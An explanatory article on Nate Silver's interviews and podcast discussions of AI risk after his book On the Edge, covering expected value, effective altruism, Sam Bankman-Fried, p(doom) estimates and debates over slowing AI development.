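# Nate Silver's interviews and podcast discussions of AI and risk after On the Edge

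## Where did Silver talk about AI after On the Edge, and what had the book said?

Nate Silver is an American election forecaster and poker player who founded the website FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and left it in 2023. He now publishes election and sports forecasts in his newsletter, *Silver Bulletin*, and consults for Polymarket, a market where people bet on elections and other events. In August 2024 he published *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*, a book about people who take calculated risks. Over the next two years he talked about AI in interviews and on *Risky Business*, the podcast he hosted with Maria Konnikova, a writer with a psychology doctorate who became a professional poker player while researching a book on the game.

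Silver told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024) that *On the Edge* took three years and conversations with some 200 people. His first research trip was to a poker tournament at a casino in Hollywood, Florida. The first half of the book is about gambling. The second half covers effective altruism, rationalism, existential risk and AI, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism.

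Silver told Cowen in July 2024 that he had sent *On the Edge* to the printer about six months earlier and had shifted his view of AI a little since then. He wrote a new preface for the paperback in February and March 2025, as he explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). Any comparison between an interview and the book therefore has to account for the edition and the time between the two.

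### The River and the Village

Silver sorts much of the American elite into two camps, which he calls the River and the Village. The River is made up of analytical, competitive risk-takers: poker players, sports bettors, hedge-fund traders, venture capitalists, crypto founders and, "upstream" where the ideas get more abstract, effective altruists and rationalists. The Village is the liberal establishment in academia, media and government. Wiblin, summarizing the book for 80,000 Hours listeners, said the River had been gaining influence at the Village's expense and the two were now in open conflict.

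People in the River like explicit models, tolerate more risk than most and enjoy being contrarian. They also practice "decoupling", which means looking at a question apart from its context. For example, a bettor who detests a politician can still calmly estimate that politician's chance of winning.

The River is a loose category. Cowen objected that it covered very different groups, and Silver allowed that they do not all think in exactly the same way. Silver still used the term on his own podcast in November 2024, when he and Konnikova discussed the influence of "Riverians" such as Elon Musk on the incoming Trump administration.

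### Expected value, ruin and equilibrium

Wiblin thought the most important trait of the River was its use of expected value to decide which risks to take. The expected value of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Silver gave a poker example in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, an interview with Jordan Schneider. A player getting two-to-one from the pot, such as one who pays $100 for a chance at the $200 already there, has to win one time in three to break even. Silver imagined reviewing such a hand with a computer and finding that the chance of winning was only 31%, which makes the expected value of the $100 call 0.31 × $200 − 0.69 × $100, or minus $7. Most people would treat 31% and 33% as the same number, but Silver considered the call a big blunder, and with practice a player learns to feel the difference. Gamblers write "+EV"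 for a bet whose expected value is positive, and Silver uses the abbreviation throughout his interviews.

A gambler can go broke making bets with positive expected value (+EV). Suppose a gambler can bet everything on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, doubling the money on heads and losing all of it on tails. Each bet is +EV, and after ten bets the average result is about six times the starting stake. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of ten heads in a row, and any other outcome leaves the gambler with nothing. The risk of ruin is the probability that a series of bets ends in losing everything. Silver told Wiblin that it is rational to maximize expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low, a rule that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, openly rejected.

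Silver found that readers grasped expected value easily but had more trouble with equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In the $100 call, suppose the caller's hand can beat only a bluff. If the opponent bluffs on more than a third of such bets, calling makes money, so the caller should always call. If the opponent bluffs less often than that, the caller should always fold. At exactly one third, the caller has no good way to exploit the opponent, and the two strategies can be in equilibrium. Poker programs called solvers calculate these frequencies for much more complicated situations. To follow them, a player has to act at random. Silver told Cowen in 2025 that he sometimes does this by glancing at the tournament clock and bluffing if the number is high.

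He also applies the idea outside cards. In the same interview he applied it to how people behave on Twitter, and on ChinaTalk to campaign fundraising emails, which stop working once voters have seen the same trick often enough.

### Effective altruists, rationalists and p(doom)

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good per dollar or hour. GiveWell, a well-known product of this way of thinking, looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. In December 2024, Silver and Konnikova joined its co-founder Elie Hassenfeld on a podcast special about giving. The rationalists are a community that is devoted to better reasoning and has long worried about AI risk. The two groups overlap heavily. Silver told Wiblin that everyone in them claims to be merely "adjacent", and that profiles of 10 or 12 people would cover most of their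 intellectual history.

Silver is an outsider to this world but has fairly regular contact with it. He has been to Manifest, a conference for prediction-market enthusiasts that he considers more rationalist than EA. When Cowen asked him about mentors in 2025, Silver named the rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz as the person he follows to keep up with AI. So he has learned a good deal of what he knows about AI from people who worry about it, though he sometimes disagrees with them.

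P(doom), a term from the same circles, is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Two people who both answer "10%" may hardly agree, because they may differ on whether to count disasters that kill a large part of humanity but not everyone, or on whether the period is this century or the next ten years. In October 2024, the hosts of *Risky Business* applied the term beyond AI when they discussed the p(doom) of nuclear war.

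Three more terms recur whenever Silver talks about the pace of AI:

- A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research.
- AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Silver usually means AI that can do most desk work competently.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

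Silver distinguishes between the last two, while many writers on AI treat them as the same or assume that one soon leads to the other. He counts AI that can do physical work as a further step.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The book also includes a Technological Richter Scale, which rates how much a technology matters, for good or ill. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the idea useful enough to deserve its own reference post, *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, which quotes Silver's definition. Like the earthquake scale that Charles Richter created in 1935, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so a 7 is ten times as powerful as a 6, and 6s occur about ten times as often as 7s. On Silver's scale, a technology of magnitude 7 arrives about once a decade, an 8 about once a century and a 9 about once a millennium.

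A thousand years should include roughly a hundred 7s, ten 8s and one 9. If each step up multiplies the effect by ten, the single 9 changes the world as much as all the 7s put together, so a forecaster who ignores 9s because they are so rare leaves out a large share of the total effect.

The comparison with earthquakes is loose. For an earthquake, one step on the scale means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy. More importantly, seismologists measure magnitude with instruments, while the magnitude of an invention is a judgment, usually made long afterwards. With AI, Silver and his interviewers were trying to make that judgment in advance. The scale does at least let someone predict that AI's impact will be enormous without predicting whether it will be good.

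### *Risky Business*

Silver and Konnikova started their podcast, *Risky Business*, three months before *On the Edge* came out. Pushkin Industries' *Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova Announce New Podcast “Risky Business”* (2024) described it as a weekly show about making good decisions, produced with iHeartPodcasts. The first full episode, "Lessons from the Final Table", appeared on 16 May 2024. When the book was released, Konnikova interviewed Silver on the show about why he had written it.

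AI was an occasional subject. Most episodes dealt with politics, poker, sport or everyday choices such as when to leave for the airport, and the presidential election took up much of the time in the autumn of 2024. By the autumn of 2025 the show was coming out twice a week, but only four of the last 28 numbered episodes had AI as a main topic, going by the episode list in Pushkin Industries' *Risky Business with Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova*. Those four include one on self-driving cars and one on a poker documentary that used AI-generated material.

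The show's hundredth and last numbered episode came out on 7 January 2026. In it, the hosts checked their predictions for 2025 and made new ones for 2026. The only later item in the feed is an extract from an unrelated audiobook, posted in February.

### The appearances in order

Silver's interviewers had different interests. Cowen pressed him on dates and probabilities in two conversations almost exactly a year apart. The investing company Motley Fool interviewed him in August 2024, the month the book was published. Wiblin told his listeners that he would mostly stick to topics Silver had not addressed elsewhere, and spent much of the time on effective altruism. Schneider, whose *ChinaTalk* is mainly about policy, asked what AI would do to presidents and elections. On *Risky Business*, Silver and Konnikova usually took their AI topics from the news, but in November 2025 their guest was Nate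 Soares, whose view is much more extreme than either of theirs. Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky and wants AI development to stop completely.

After the podcast ended, Silver kept discussing AI elsewhere, increasingly as a political issue. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a video conversation for his newsletter, he talked with the writer Jasmine Sun, who had just returned from a reporting trip to the Midwest. Then, a week before the November midterms, he went on Ezra Klein's podcast. According to Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026), he described the elections as an early test of how voters feel about AI and its data centers.

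| Date | Appearance | AI subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 (recorded) | Cowen, Conversations with Tyler | When AI will forecast as well as superforecasters |
| August 2024 | Motley Fool | AI as one of the book's themes |
| Early September 2024 (recorded) | Wiblin, 80,000 Hours | Effective altruism, and whether slowing AI is selfish |
| 9 October 2024 | *Risky Business* | The hosts' p(doom) after developments at OpenAI |
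| 30 January 2025 | *Risky Business* | The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and national AI strategy |
| 17 April 2025 | *Risky Business* | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress |
| 23 July 2025 (recorded) | Cowen, Conversations with Tyler | A year of AI progress, and AGI versus superintelligence |
| Summer 2025 | *Risky Business* | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan |
| Summer 2025 | *Risky Business* | OpenAI's model GPT-5 |
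| September 2025 | Schneider, ChinaTalk | Scenarios for AI, and its use in politics |
| 8 October 2025 | *Risky Business* | OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 |
| 15 November 2025 | *Risky Business*, with Soares | The case for halting AI development |
| By August 2026 | Sun, *Silver Bulletin* | Hostility to data centers, and AI policy |
| 27 October 2026 | Ezra Klein's podcast | AI and data centers in the midterms |

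Silver's most recent statement on AI came on 24 November 2026, when he posted a passage from that day's newsletter criticizing the AI labs' race toward superintelligence (Silver, 2026).

Quotations from these conversations need some care. The transcripts of *Risky Business* are machine-made and sometimes attribute one speaker's words to another. This is an especially easy mistake to make in the Soares episode, where two of the speakers are named Nate. More polished transcripts have slips too. In the 2024 interview, Cowen seems to compare American politics to "criminology", but he had just heard that Silver's father studied the Soviet Union and almost certainly said "Kremlinology". A year later, Silver guesses on tape that the date is 21 July, while the published recording date is the 23rd. Neither slip changes the meaning of what Silver said about AI, but a misheard word or mislabeled speaker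 could easily do so in a passage that gives a probability or a date.

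## What did Silver think effective altruists get wrong?

Silver told both Cowen and Wiblin in 2024 that he mostly likes effective altruists. He told 80,000 Hours that they are intelligent, that most are truly unselfish, and that billionaires who give carefully under EA's influence do a huge amount of good. When Wiblin asked whether anyone else did better at philanthropy or career advice, Silver could suggest only the Gates Foundation.

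He also accepts the basic case for putting numbers on moral choices. A dog named Dakota once ran into the New York subway about an hour before rush hour, and transit officials shut down the F train, one of the busiest commuter lines, to protect it. They weighed the dog's life against the delay to many commuters, one of whom might have been an emergency worker on the way to a hospital. Silver would like governments to do this kind of weighing openly and more often, within limits set by individual rights.

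### Trust and feedback

Cowen told Silver that he also mostly liked EA but kept noticing some "epistemic defect" in its members, meaning a flaw in how they form beliefs. Silver said on Conversations with Tyler that they are too trusting. In his view, poker players learn to be suspicious because they have met many clever people who win a couple of tournaments and sound better than they play. EAs are similarly analytical but have not had that training.

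Silver also thinks effective altruists trust their models too much because they lack "skin in the game", a personal stake in being right. A sports bettor with a bad model soon finds out by losing money, but a donor with a bad model of a distant charity may never find out. Without that stake, Silver told Wiblin, EAs learn less about the limits of models. Someone labels an estimate as rough, and later everyone forgets the label. Silver's example was the attempt to compare animals' moral worth by counting neurons, which can make an elephant count for more than a person.

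Errors like this matter more as the easy opportunities run out. If a model rates one charity 50 times better than another, even a tenfold mistake won't change which ranks higher, but a small mistake can reverse the ranking if the difference is only 10%. Wiblin asked whether this was already happening at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to EA. Silver thought its charitable giving was probably still doing a lot of good.

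A lack of skin in the game does not fully explain why EAs trusted Sam Bankman-Fried. The venture firm Sequoia Capital had money at stake and praised him too, though Silver could reply that a top venture firm invests in so many startups that one fraud hardly hurts it. EAs, however, had a great deal to lose, because they were relying on Bankman-Fried for a large part of their future funding, and they still did not examine him closely enough. Silver told Cowen that Bankman-Fried's admirers each assumed somebody else had checked.

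Wiblin thought EAs had since become less trusting and asked whether they had now got it right. Silver said maybe, but that they were probably still a little too trusting.

### Can impartial people survive?

Silver's more unusual objection was to impartial utilitarianism, which he associates with the philosopher Peter Singer. On this view, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and a stranger's wellbeing counts as much as your own or your family's. Silver thinks people who live this way will lose out to people who don't. In his analogy, a football team that trains hard always beats one that considers competition destructive and just kicks the ball around for fun.

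Silver's argument is about equilibrium. In a world of 8 billion people, somebody will eventually exploit any opening that a group leaves. If a government bails out banks whose risky bets fail, a few banks will work this out within some years or decades and make riskier bets. In the same way, a movement that tolerates intellectual dishonesty will end up with dishonest people in prominent positions. Cowen agreed that without some partiality there is no "incentive compatibility", the economist's term for an arrangement in which people serve their own interests by doing what it requires of them.

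Wiblin pointed out that this seems to lead to EA drawing clearer boundaries, doing more for the people inside them and less for strangers. He expected plenty of criticism of such a movement. Silver mostly stood by his argument, and worried that others would trample a group unwilling to defend its turf and somewhat favor its own. He also wanted a compromise between common sense and Singer's demands, and thought giving away 10% of one's income was a decent one. He disliked Singer's suggestion that someone who has just given to charity should still feel guilty about a nice dinner with a bottle of French wine.

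His argument gives altruists more reason to be suspicious than to be partial. A family that receives a malaria net is not exploiting the donor. One of EA's most celebrated members did exploit the movement, and a stronger habit of favoring insiders would probably have protected him for longer.

### Bankman-Fried's bet

Bankman-Fried made a fortune trading cryptocurrency and promised to give it away. By 2022 he was the biggest single source of money committed to EA and to projects to protect the far future, according to 80,000 Hours. He had also used FTX customers' deposits to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

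Silver thought the warning signs were public, and he most often cited an answer Bankman-Fried gave to Cowen in January 2022. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to the welfare of society. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted after making sure that the two Earths would not interact, since humanity might have colonized a reachable second Earth anyway. When Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing double or nothing would almost certainly end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

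Silver retold this to Wiblin as a 50/50 bet between blowing up the world and making it slightly more than twice as good. The odds differ a little from Cowen's, but the problem is the same. Suppose a win multiplies the world's value by 2.02. The expected value of one round is 0.5 × 2.02 = 1.01, a gain of 1%, so someone who only maximizes expected value plays, and has the same reason to play again after every win.

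| Rounds | Chance the world survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 34 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,131 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.3 million | 1.22 |

As with the gambler who bets everything on a 60% coin, the average keeps rising while ruin becomes almost certain.

Gamblers have a standard way of avoiding this, the Kelly criterion, which Silver mentioned to Wiblin but did not go into. It sizes bets so that money grows as fast as possible in the long run. If *p* is the probability of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked, a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* of their money. Here that is 0.5 − 0.5/1.02, or about 1%. In Cowen's version, with a 51% chance of doubling, it is 2%. The formula comes from maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. Since the logarithm falls toward minus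 infinity as wealth approaches zero, a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose. Cowen's game doesn't allow staking only part of the Earth, so a Kelly bettor would refuse to play.

However, the Kelly criterion does not settle how a donor should gamble. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes a case in which repeated double-or-nothing bets make sense. A donor can afford to save one in 1,024 residents, and winning ten bets in a row, each with a 51% chance, would pay for saving them all. Each resident's chance of survival is 1 in 1,024 if the donor does not play, but 1 in 840 if the donor keeps playing. So every resident should want the donor to gamble, even though the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

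This works because the residents will die unless the donor saves them, and because the last dollar saves as many lives as the first. Cowen's game lacks the first feature because the people at risk would otherwise go on living. The gains go to people on a new planet who would otherwise not exist.

### Was the method at fault, or the man?

Wiblin had never believed that Bankman-Fried meant it. He said that philosophers often say such things in seminars, but almost none of them would act on them. Silver thought Bankman-Fried was fairly serious. The two had talked five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried had consistently told Silver that anyone who does not risk destroying himself is not taking enough risk.

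Wiblin still wondered why Bankman-Fried would risk ruin for a trillion dollars. A billion would already have paid for much of what he wanted to fund in areas such as AI risk, and with ten billion he would have struggled to find anything more to fund. Silver answered that Bankman-Fried claimed to value the second $100 billion as much as the first, because he planned to give it all away or had ambitions, such as buying the presidency, on which he could spend any amount.

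Wiblin had once been more sympathetic to this kind of reasoning. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes him telling Bankman-Fried that someone trying to do good does not really face declining returns on the amount one person can make, and so "kind of want[s] to just be risk neutral". Wiblin hedged even then, and he was talking about doing good in general, whereas in 2024 he had smaller causes in mind. Still, an EA interviewer had offered Bankman-Fried a respectable version of his own view, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

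Silver judged Bankman-Fried "a pretty bad EV maximiser". Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, an interview for Fortune, reports that Silver thought Bankman-Fried could not recognize that Bitcoin might fall. Bankman-Fried's judgment did not improve after his arrest. A few months before the trial, Silver asked him whether he would accept a hypothetical plea deal of two years in prison, and he said he would have to think about it. Silver estimated that Bankman-Fried added 10 or 15 years to his sentence by insisting on testifying.

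Silver partly blamed success, which he thinks can put people on "tilt", the poker term for playing emotionally in a way that lowers expected value. He thinks winning can be just as bad as the losing streaks most people associate with tilt, especially when a few contrarian bets pay off and prove everyone else wrong. He also wondered whether Bankman-Fried wanted to destroy himself. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda and later quit, had told Silver that Bankman-Fried did not think prison sounded so bad, because he felt little pleasure in ordinary life.

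Wiblin preferred to use expected value alongside common sense, rules of thumb and other people's opinions. He did not want to call it wrong in theory, and he thought that giving it up because people calculate badly would be too extreme. But he also suggested that the method might have had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried's theft. He thought Bankman-Fried should have put a massive penalty on stealing, and that better arithmetic would not have helped if his values included no such penalty. Silver agreed about common sense. He has come to think that behavior that looks irrational is often sensible, and that people give too much weight to whatever they can count.

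Silver was describing two separate faults. A trader who thinks Bitcoin cannot fall has the probabilities wrong and needs better estimates. Someone who accepts Cowen's game knows the exact probabilities and has calculated the expected value correctly. He would need a different rule to refuse, such as Silver's own requirement to keep the risk of ruin very low. "Bad maximizer" describes only the trader. Silver came closer to describing both faults when he told Confino that the destructive part was the combination of terrible risk assessment and a willingness to gamble everything.

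### Sam Altman

Silver's book compares Bankman-Fried with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Silver interviewed Altman in mid-2022, when OpenAI knew how fast its models were improving but most of the public did not. Altman openly reasoned in terms of expected value. In Silver's retelling, he said that AI could go very badly, even catastrophically, but would also end global poverty and lengthen lives, so the risk was worth taking.

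Silver did not think Altman would take the bet at 50/50, though one source told him that Altman might at 90/10. Altman's statement that he valued his friends and family far more than strangers reassured Silver, because a strict utilitarian would not say that. Wiblin took Silver to mean that Altman has good judgment and makes bets with positive expected value, while Bankman-Fried made bad ones. Wiblin did not consider that a deep difference, because both men would still be gambling with other people's wellbeing.

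He proposed two other differences between Bankman-Fried and Altman. Bankman-Fried hid the risk from his customers, while Altman has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which gives governments and voters a chance to intervene. FTX's depositors bore the losses without sharing in the gains, whereas almost everyone stands to benefit if AI goes well. Silver agreed that Altman's openness mattered. He thought people outside the tech world were wrong to assume Altman talks about danger only because it suits him.

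Openness helps people less when they cannot act on it. FTX customers who learned the truth could have tried to withdraw their money, but nobody can opt out of a gamble on AI. Wiblin himself said later in the interview that people in Nigeria, for example, have no say in the risks that OpenAI takes. Altman's candor is also hard to separate from his taste for provocation. Silver told Confino that Altman was "very much in that troll camp", citing Altman's reported search for $7 trillion to build AI chips.

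### What Silver would change

Silver's main proposal was to break EA up, as American courts broke up Standard Oil. He suggested a US branch and an Oxford branch, or separate organizations for philanthropy and existential risk, perhaps with one big conference a year. One team could care a lot about public relations while another took up free speech. Wiblin largely agreed. He said some people had thought 15 years earlier that EA was too broad, and he wished it had split into more camps, if only because outsiders cannot tell whether they are dealing with "the poverty people" or "the AI people".

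Smaller groups would stop one scandal from damaging everyone who shares the EA name. They would not by themselves have stopped Bankman-Fried, since several organizations can take money from the same donor. To stop him, EA would have needed more independent funders, or someone whose job was to investigate the existing ones. Silver came close to saying this when he complained that a movement devoted to assessing risk had not assessed the risks to itself.

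Silver was "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. It appealed to him because it requires working out the equilibrium before acting. It clearly forbids stealing from customers, for example, even if a particular theft seemed to do more good than harm. Wiblin raised the well-known objection that any rule can be made more specific ("do not steal, except in exactly this situation") until it recommends the best individual act again. He did not know how to fix that, but thought the rules worked much better in practice. He added that EA's founders had tried to keep the attractive part of utilitarianism, helping others a lot at little sacrifice to oneself, and drop the rest. Silver liked that aim but still saw more of Singer's thinking in the movement than he wanted.

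Silver also wanted more people with an outside view, particularly in work on AI. He noted that films about aliens always bring in a linguist or an anthropologist, and he suggested recruiting religious believers too, because AI raises questions about consciousness. Wiblin thought the lack of outside views was partly correcting itself as more people came to worry about AI.

### How the community responded

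The people Silver criticized in the 80,000 Hours interview wrote little in response. Its announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, received two comments. One reader asked what the other colors should stand for, since Silver had spoken of dividing EA into orange, blue, yellow, green and purple teams. The other complained that Silver misused the concepts of formal game theory. That complaint is fair, because Silver never specified the players, strategies and payoffs that a formal argument needs. But his claim that cheats will find and exploit a group that never checks for them does not depend on formal game theory.

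Rationalists wrote much more about the book. *Book review* (2024), which also appeared on LessWrong, called it a valuable way to understand analytical risk-takers. That review came out on 30 August, before Wiblin and Silver recorded their conversation. Mowshowitz joked in *Book Review* that he was the second most likely person, after Silver, to have written the book. Neither review responded to what Silver said in the interviews.

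EAs were also criticizing themselves independently of Silver. *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, a post on the EA Forum, warned of what Ryan Carey calls "risky beneficentrism", roughly a mission to do good combined with a large appetite for risk. It urged the community to develop an "immune system" against such ideas and to dissociate itself from leaders who still held them. This criticism is close to Silver's, but the post says more than he did about what to do.

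By July 2025 Silver had become harsher. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that EA had taken a lot of hits over Bankman-Fried but "probably should have taken more reputational damage", because there had been so many signs, including Bankman-Fried's interview with Cowen. The timing of that interview supports Silver. Bankman-Fried recorded his answer ten months before 80,000 Hours added a notice to its own interview with him saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example. But the answer was evidence of how much risk he would accept, not that he was taking customers' money. After hearing it, Cowen asked whether utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried would reject, then moved on to cryptocurrency regulation.

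## How likely did Silver think an AI catastrophe was, and did he want AI slowed?

Wiblin said on 80,000 Hours that Silver's book puts the risk of doom from AI at 2–20%. Neither man defined doom or gave a time frame for it in the interview. The range is wide, but even its low end is more than a negligible risk, and even its high end does not make catastrophe the most likely outcome.

Silver told Wiblin that some people's p(doom) includes a world in which humans survive but give up most of their power, which would raise the number.

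Silver said that the philosopher Toby Ord gives civilization a one-in-six chance of destroying itself every decade. Ord's actual estimate, in his book *The Precipice*, is one in six over the next hundred years, from all causes, not only AI. At one in six per decade, humanity's chance of getting through the century would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%, compared with 83% on Ord's estimate.

### Experts or superforecasters?

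Wiblin was surprised that Silver, a professional forecaster, trusted AI experts over superforecasters. Both groups had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Wiblin recalled that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing doom at 0.2% and AI experts put the chance of extinction at 2%, by a date he had forgotten.

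The date was 2100, and both of Wiblin's figures were too low. The institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together, and its full report also gives them for AI alone. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
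| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Silver's 2–20% range includes the AI experts' medians for both AI catastrophe and extinction. It barely includes the superforecasters' median for catastrophe and excludes their median for extinction. So if Silver meant catastrophe by "doom", he was closer to the superforecasters than Wiblin suggested in his question.

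Silver told Wiblin that he sided with the experts because many of them know the rationalist community and have already learned about the biases that forecasters try to avoid, in addition to knowing their subject. He thought this made them an exception among insiders, who usually have more information than outsiders but worse habits of reasoning, and sometimes bad incentives too.

Wiblin objected that people may become AI experts because they already believe AI is dangerous. Silver accepted that this could distort a survey of people who work on AI risk, but said some of the median estimates in surveys by the researcher Katja Grace reach 5% or 10%. Her surveys cover researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, including people outside safety work, so Wiblin's objection applies less to them.

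Silver also told Wiblin that he worried about groupthink among people working on AI risk. Speaking of elections, he warned against treating forecasts as independent when experts follow prediction markets and the markets follow the experts. The same warning applies to AI experts who learned how to think about the danger from the same few rationalist writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

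By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

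That helps Silver's case only somewhat. Superforecasters who underrated how fast AI would improve may also have underrated its danger, but a person can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a powerful AI would kill anyone.

### Is it selfish to stop AI?

Even with a risk of up to 20%, Silver did not favor a long halt to AI. In the book, as Wiblin summarized it, Silver allows that short pauses could be reasonable but says it would be selfish of people with good lives in rich countries to block AI for decades. Silver told 80,000 Hours that if every country lived as well as Norway, he might agree to stop. Humanity could then focus on long-term survival, through nuclear disarmament, asteroid defenses and perhaps space colonies. But most of the world is far poorer than Norway, and he asked what right "wealthy Westerners" had to stop AI now.

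He also doubted that the world would keep getting richer without AI. He said that global economic growth peaked around the 1970s by most measures, and that falling birth rates may leave too few workers to support the old.

Wiblin liked the argument because critics usually accuse Silicon Valley of building AI for its own benefit. He expected the gains to reach almost everyone if things went reasonably well, with the poorest gaining most. Silver mostly agreed but thought the winners might be surprising. If AI taught every poker player to play nearly perfectly, for example, the advantage would go to those who stay calm and read other people's body language.

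The longest worthwhile delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. Wiblin imagined humanity deciding how long to wait to cut the risk of doom from 20% to 15%. If doom means that everyone dies, that reduction would save 400 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a delay would have to last six or seven years before the deaths it allowed equaled the lives it saved. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even delay would be more than 60 years.

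This calculation leaves out the higher living standards that Silver cared about. It also leaves out future generations, but counting only people now alive is a fair test of his view because he avoids the question of whether creating more people is good. A halt lasting decades could be quite unselfish if it reduced the risk by that much, but it would be harder to defend if researchers learned nothing from the extra time.

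Silver's case for waiting also depended on being able to stop AI later. He imagined a button that would end AI development permanently, and said it was "key" that people would get another chance to press it in ten years. Waiting would keep the choice open and give people ten years to learn more, without giving up everything AI might offer. He found waiting easier to recommend in 2024 because more people had become aware of the danger and progress in language models seemed to have slowed. He thought a very fast jump to superhuman AI had become less likely.

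This is an argument against an irreversible halt, but only a weak one against a pause, which also keeps the choice open. The second chance is also worth nothing if AI becomes uncontrollable in year six.

### Who gets to decide?

Wiblin's remark about Nigerians, who have no say in the risks OpenAI takes, was part of a wider complaint that the world's poor were being cheated. American voters, a handful of Chinese Communist Party officials and perhaps some British voters have some influence. Almost everyone else has none, whether they would accept more risk than Americans do or less.

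The objection weakens Silver's charge of selfishness, because he was also guessing what poor people would choose. They have more to gain from AI than he does, but they would also die in an extinction.

Silver replied with the button but didn't say who should press it. Earlier he had suggested that a good deal of power lies with an even smaller group, the engineers at AI labs, who cast "silent votes" because they could leave.

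When Wiblin asked about a global referendum, Silver offered an idea from Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, that governments could pick citizens at random to deliberate, as courts pick juries. Silver thinks democracy works better than people assume, partly because voters are fairly good at detecting nonsense. A panel drawn from the whole world would meet Wiblin's objection, though someone would still have to enforce its decisions on the AI labs.

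### Harms short of doom

Silver told Wiblin that he also feared "mild dystopias". One is "hyper-commodified casino capitalism", in which companies know so much about their customers that they take all the consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. Someone who would pay up to $900 for a $600 flight from New York to London gets $300 of consumer surplus. An airline that can work this out with an algorithm will charge $900. People who understand the algorithms might still get good deals, while everyone else gets "suckered in". Silver called this catastrophic but not existential.

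In July 2025, Silver told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that Delta was using AI to charge different customers different prices, and that there should probably be a law about it. He said competition protects him to some extent, because several airlines fly most routes from New York. Cowen answered that if all of them set prices with the same algorithm, the effect would resemble collusion. Silver expected a strong public backlash.

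He also worried "quite a bit" about a loss of agency. A few chief executives and their AIs might end up making 90% of the world's decisions, while everyone else plays excellent video games and has only nominal control over their lives.

Silver said he would probably spend more on AI safety than donors did in 2024. He hesitated because he thought research meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable or attract more investment. He also called for linguists and anthropologists to work on AI, which was nearly the reverse of his complaint during the pandemic that governments were listening to too many public-health specialists and too few economists.

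### Why his p(doom) rose

When Silver wrote the paperback's preface in early 2025, his p(doom) was higher than it had been in the book. That July, he explained to Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he had written the preface when Elon Musk had great influence in the White House, the government was pushing AI forward, and new tariffs were taking effect. He did not give Cowen a new number.

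These reasons are more political than technological. Silver told Cowen in the same conversation that AI had progressed slightly less than he expected over the past year, and that he was not convinced of an "intelligence explosion". It is consistent to expect both slower progress and more danger if the people in charge seem less careful.

Cowen teased Silver for believing that AI could not match a superforecaster but could "do us all in". Silver said he was worried about people killing other people, with AI making it easier to commit terrorism or produce weapons or dangerous chemicals. "That wouldn't be doom," Cowen replied. He called such attacks bad events and said drones already do great harm every day.

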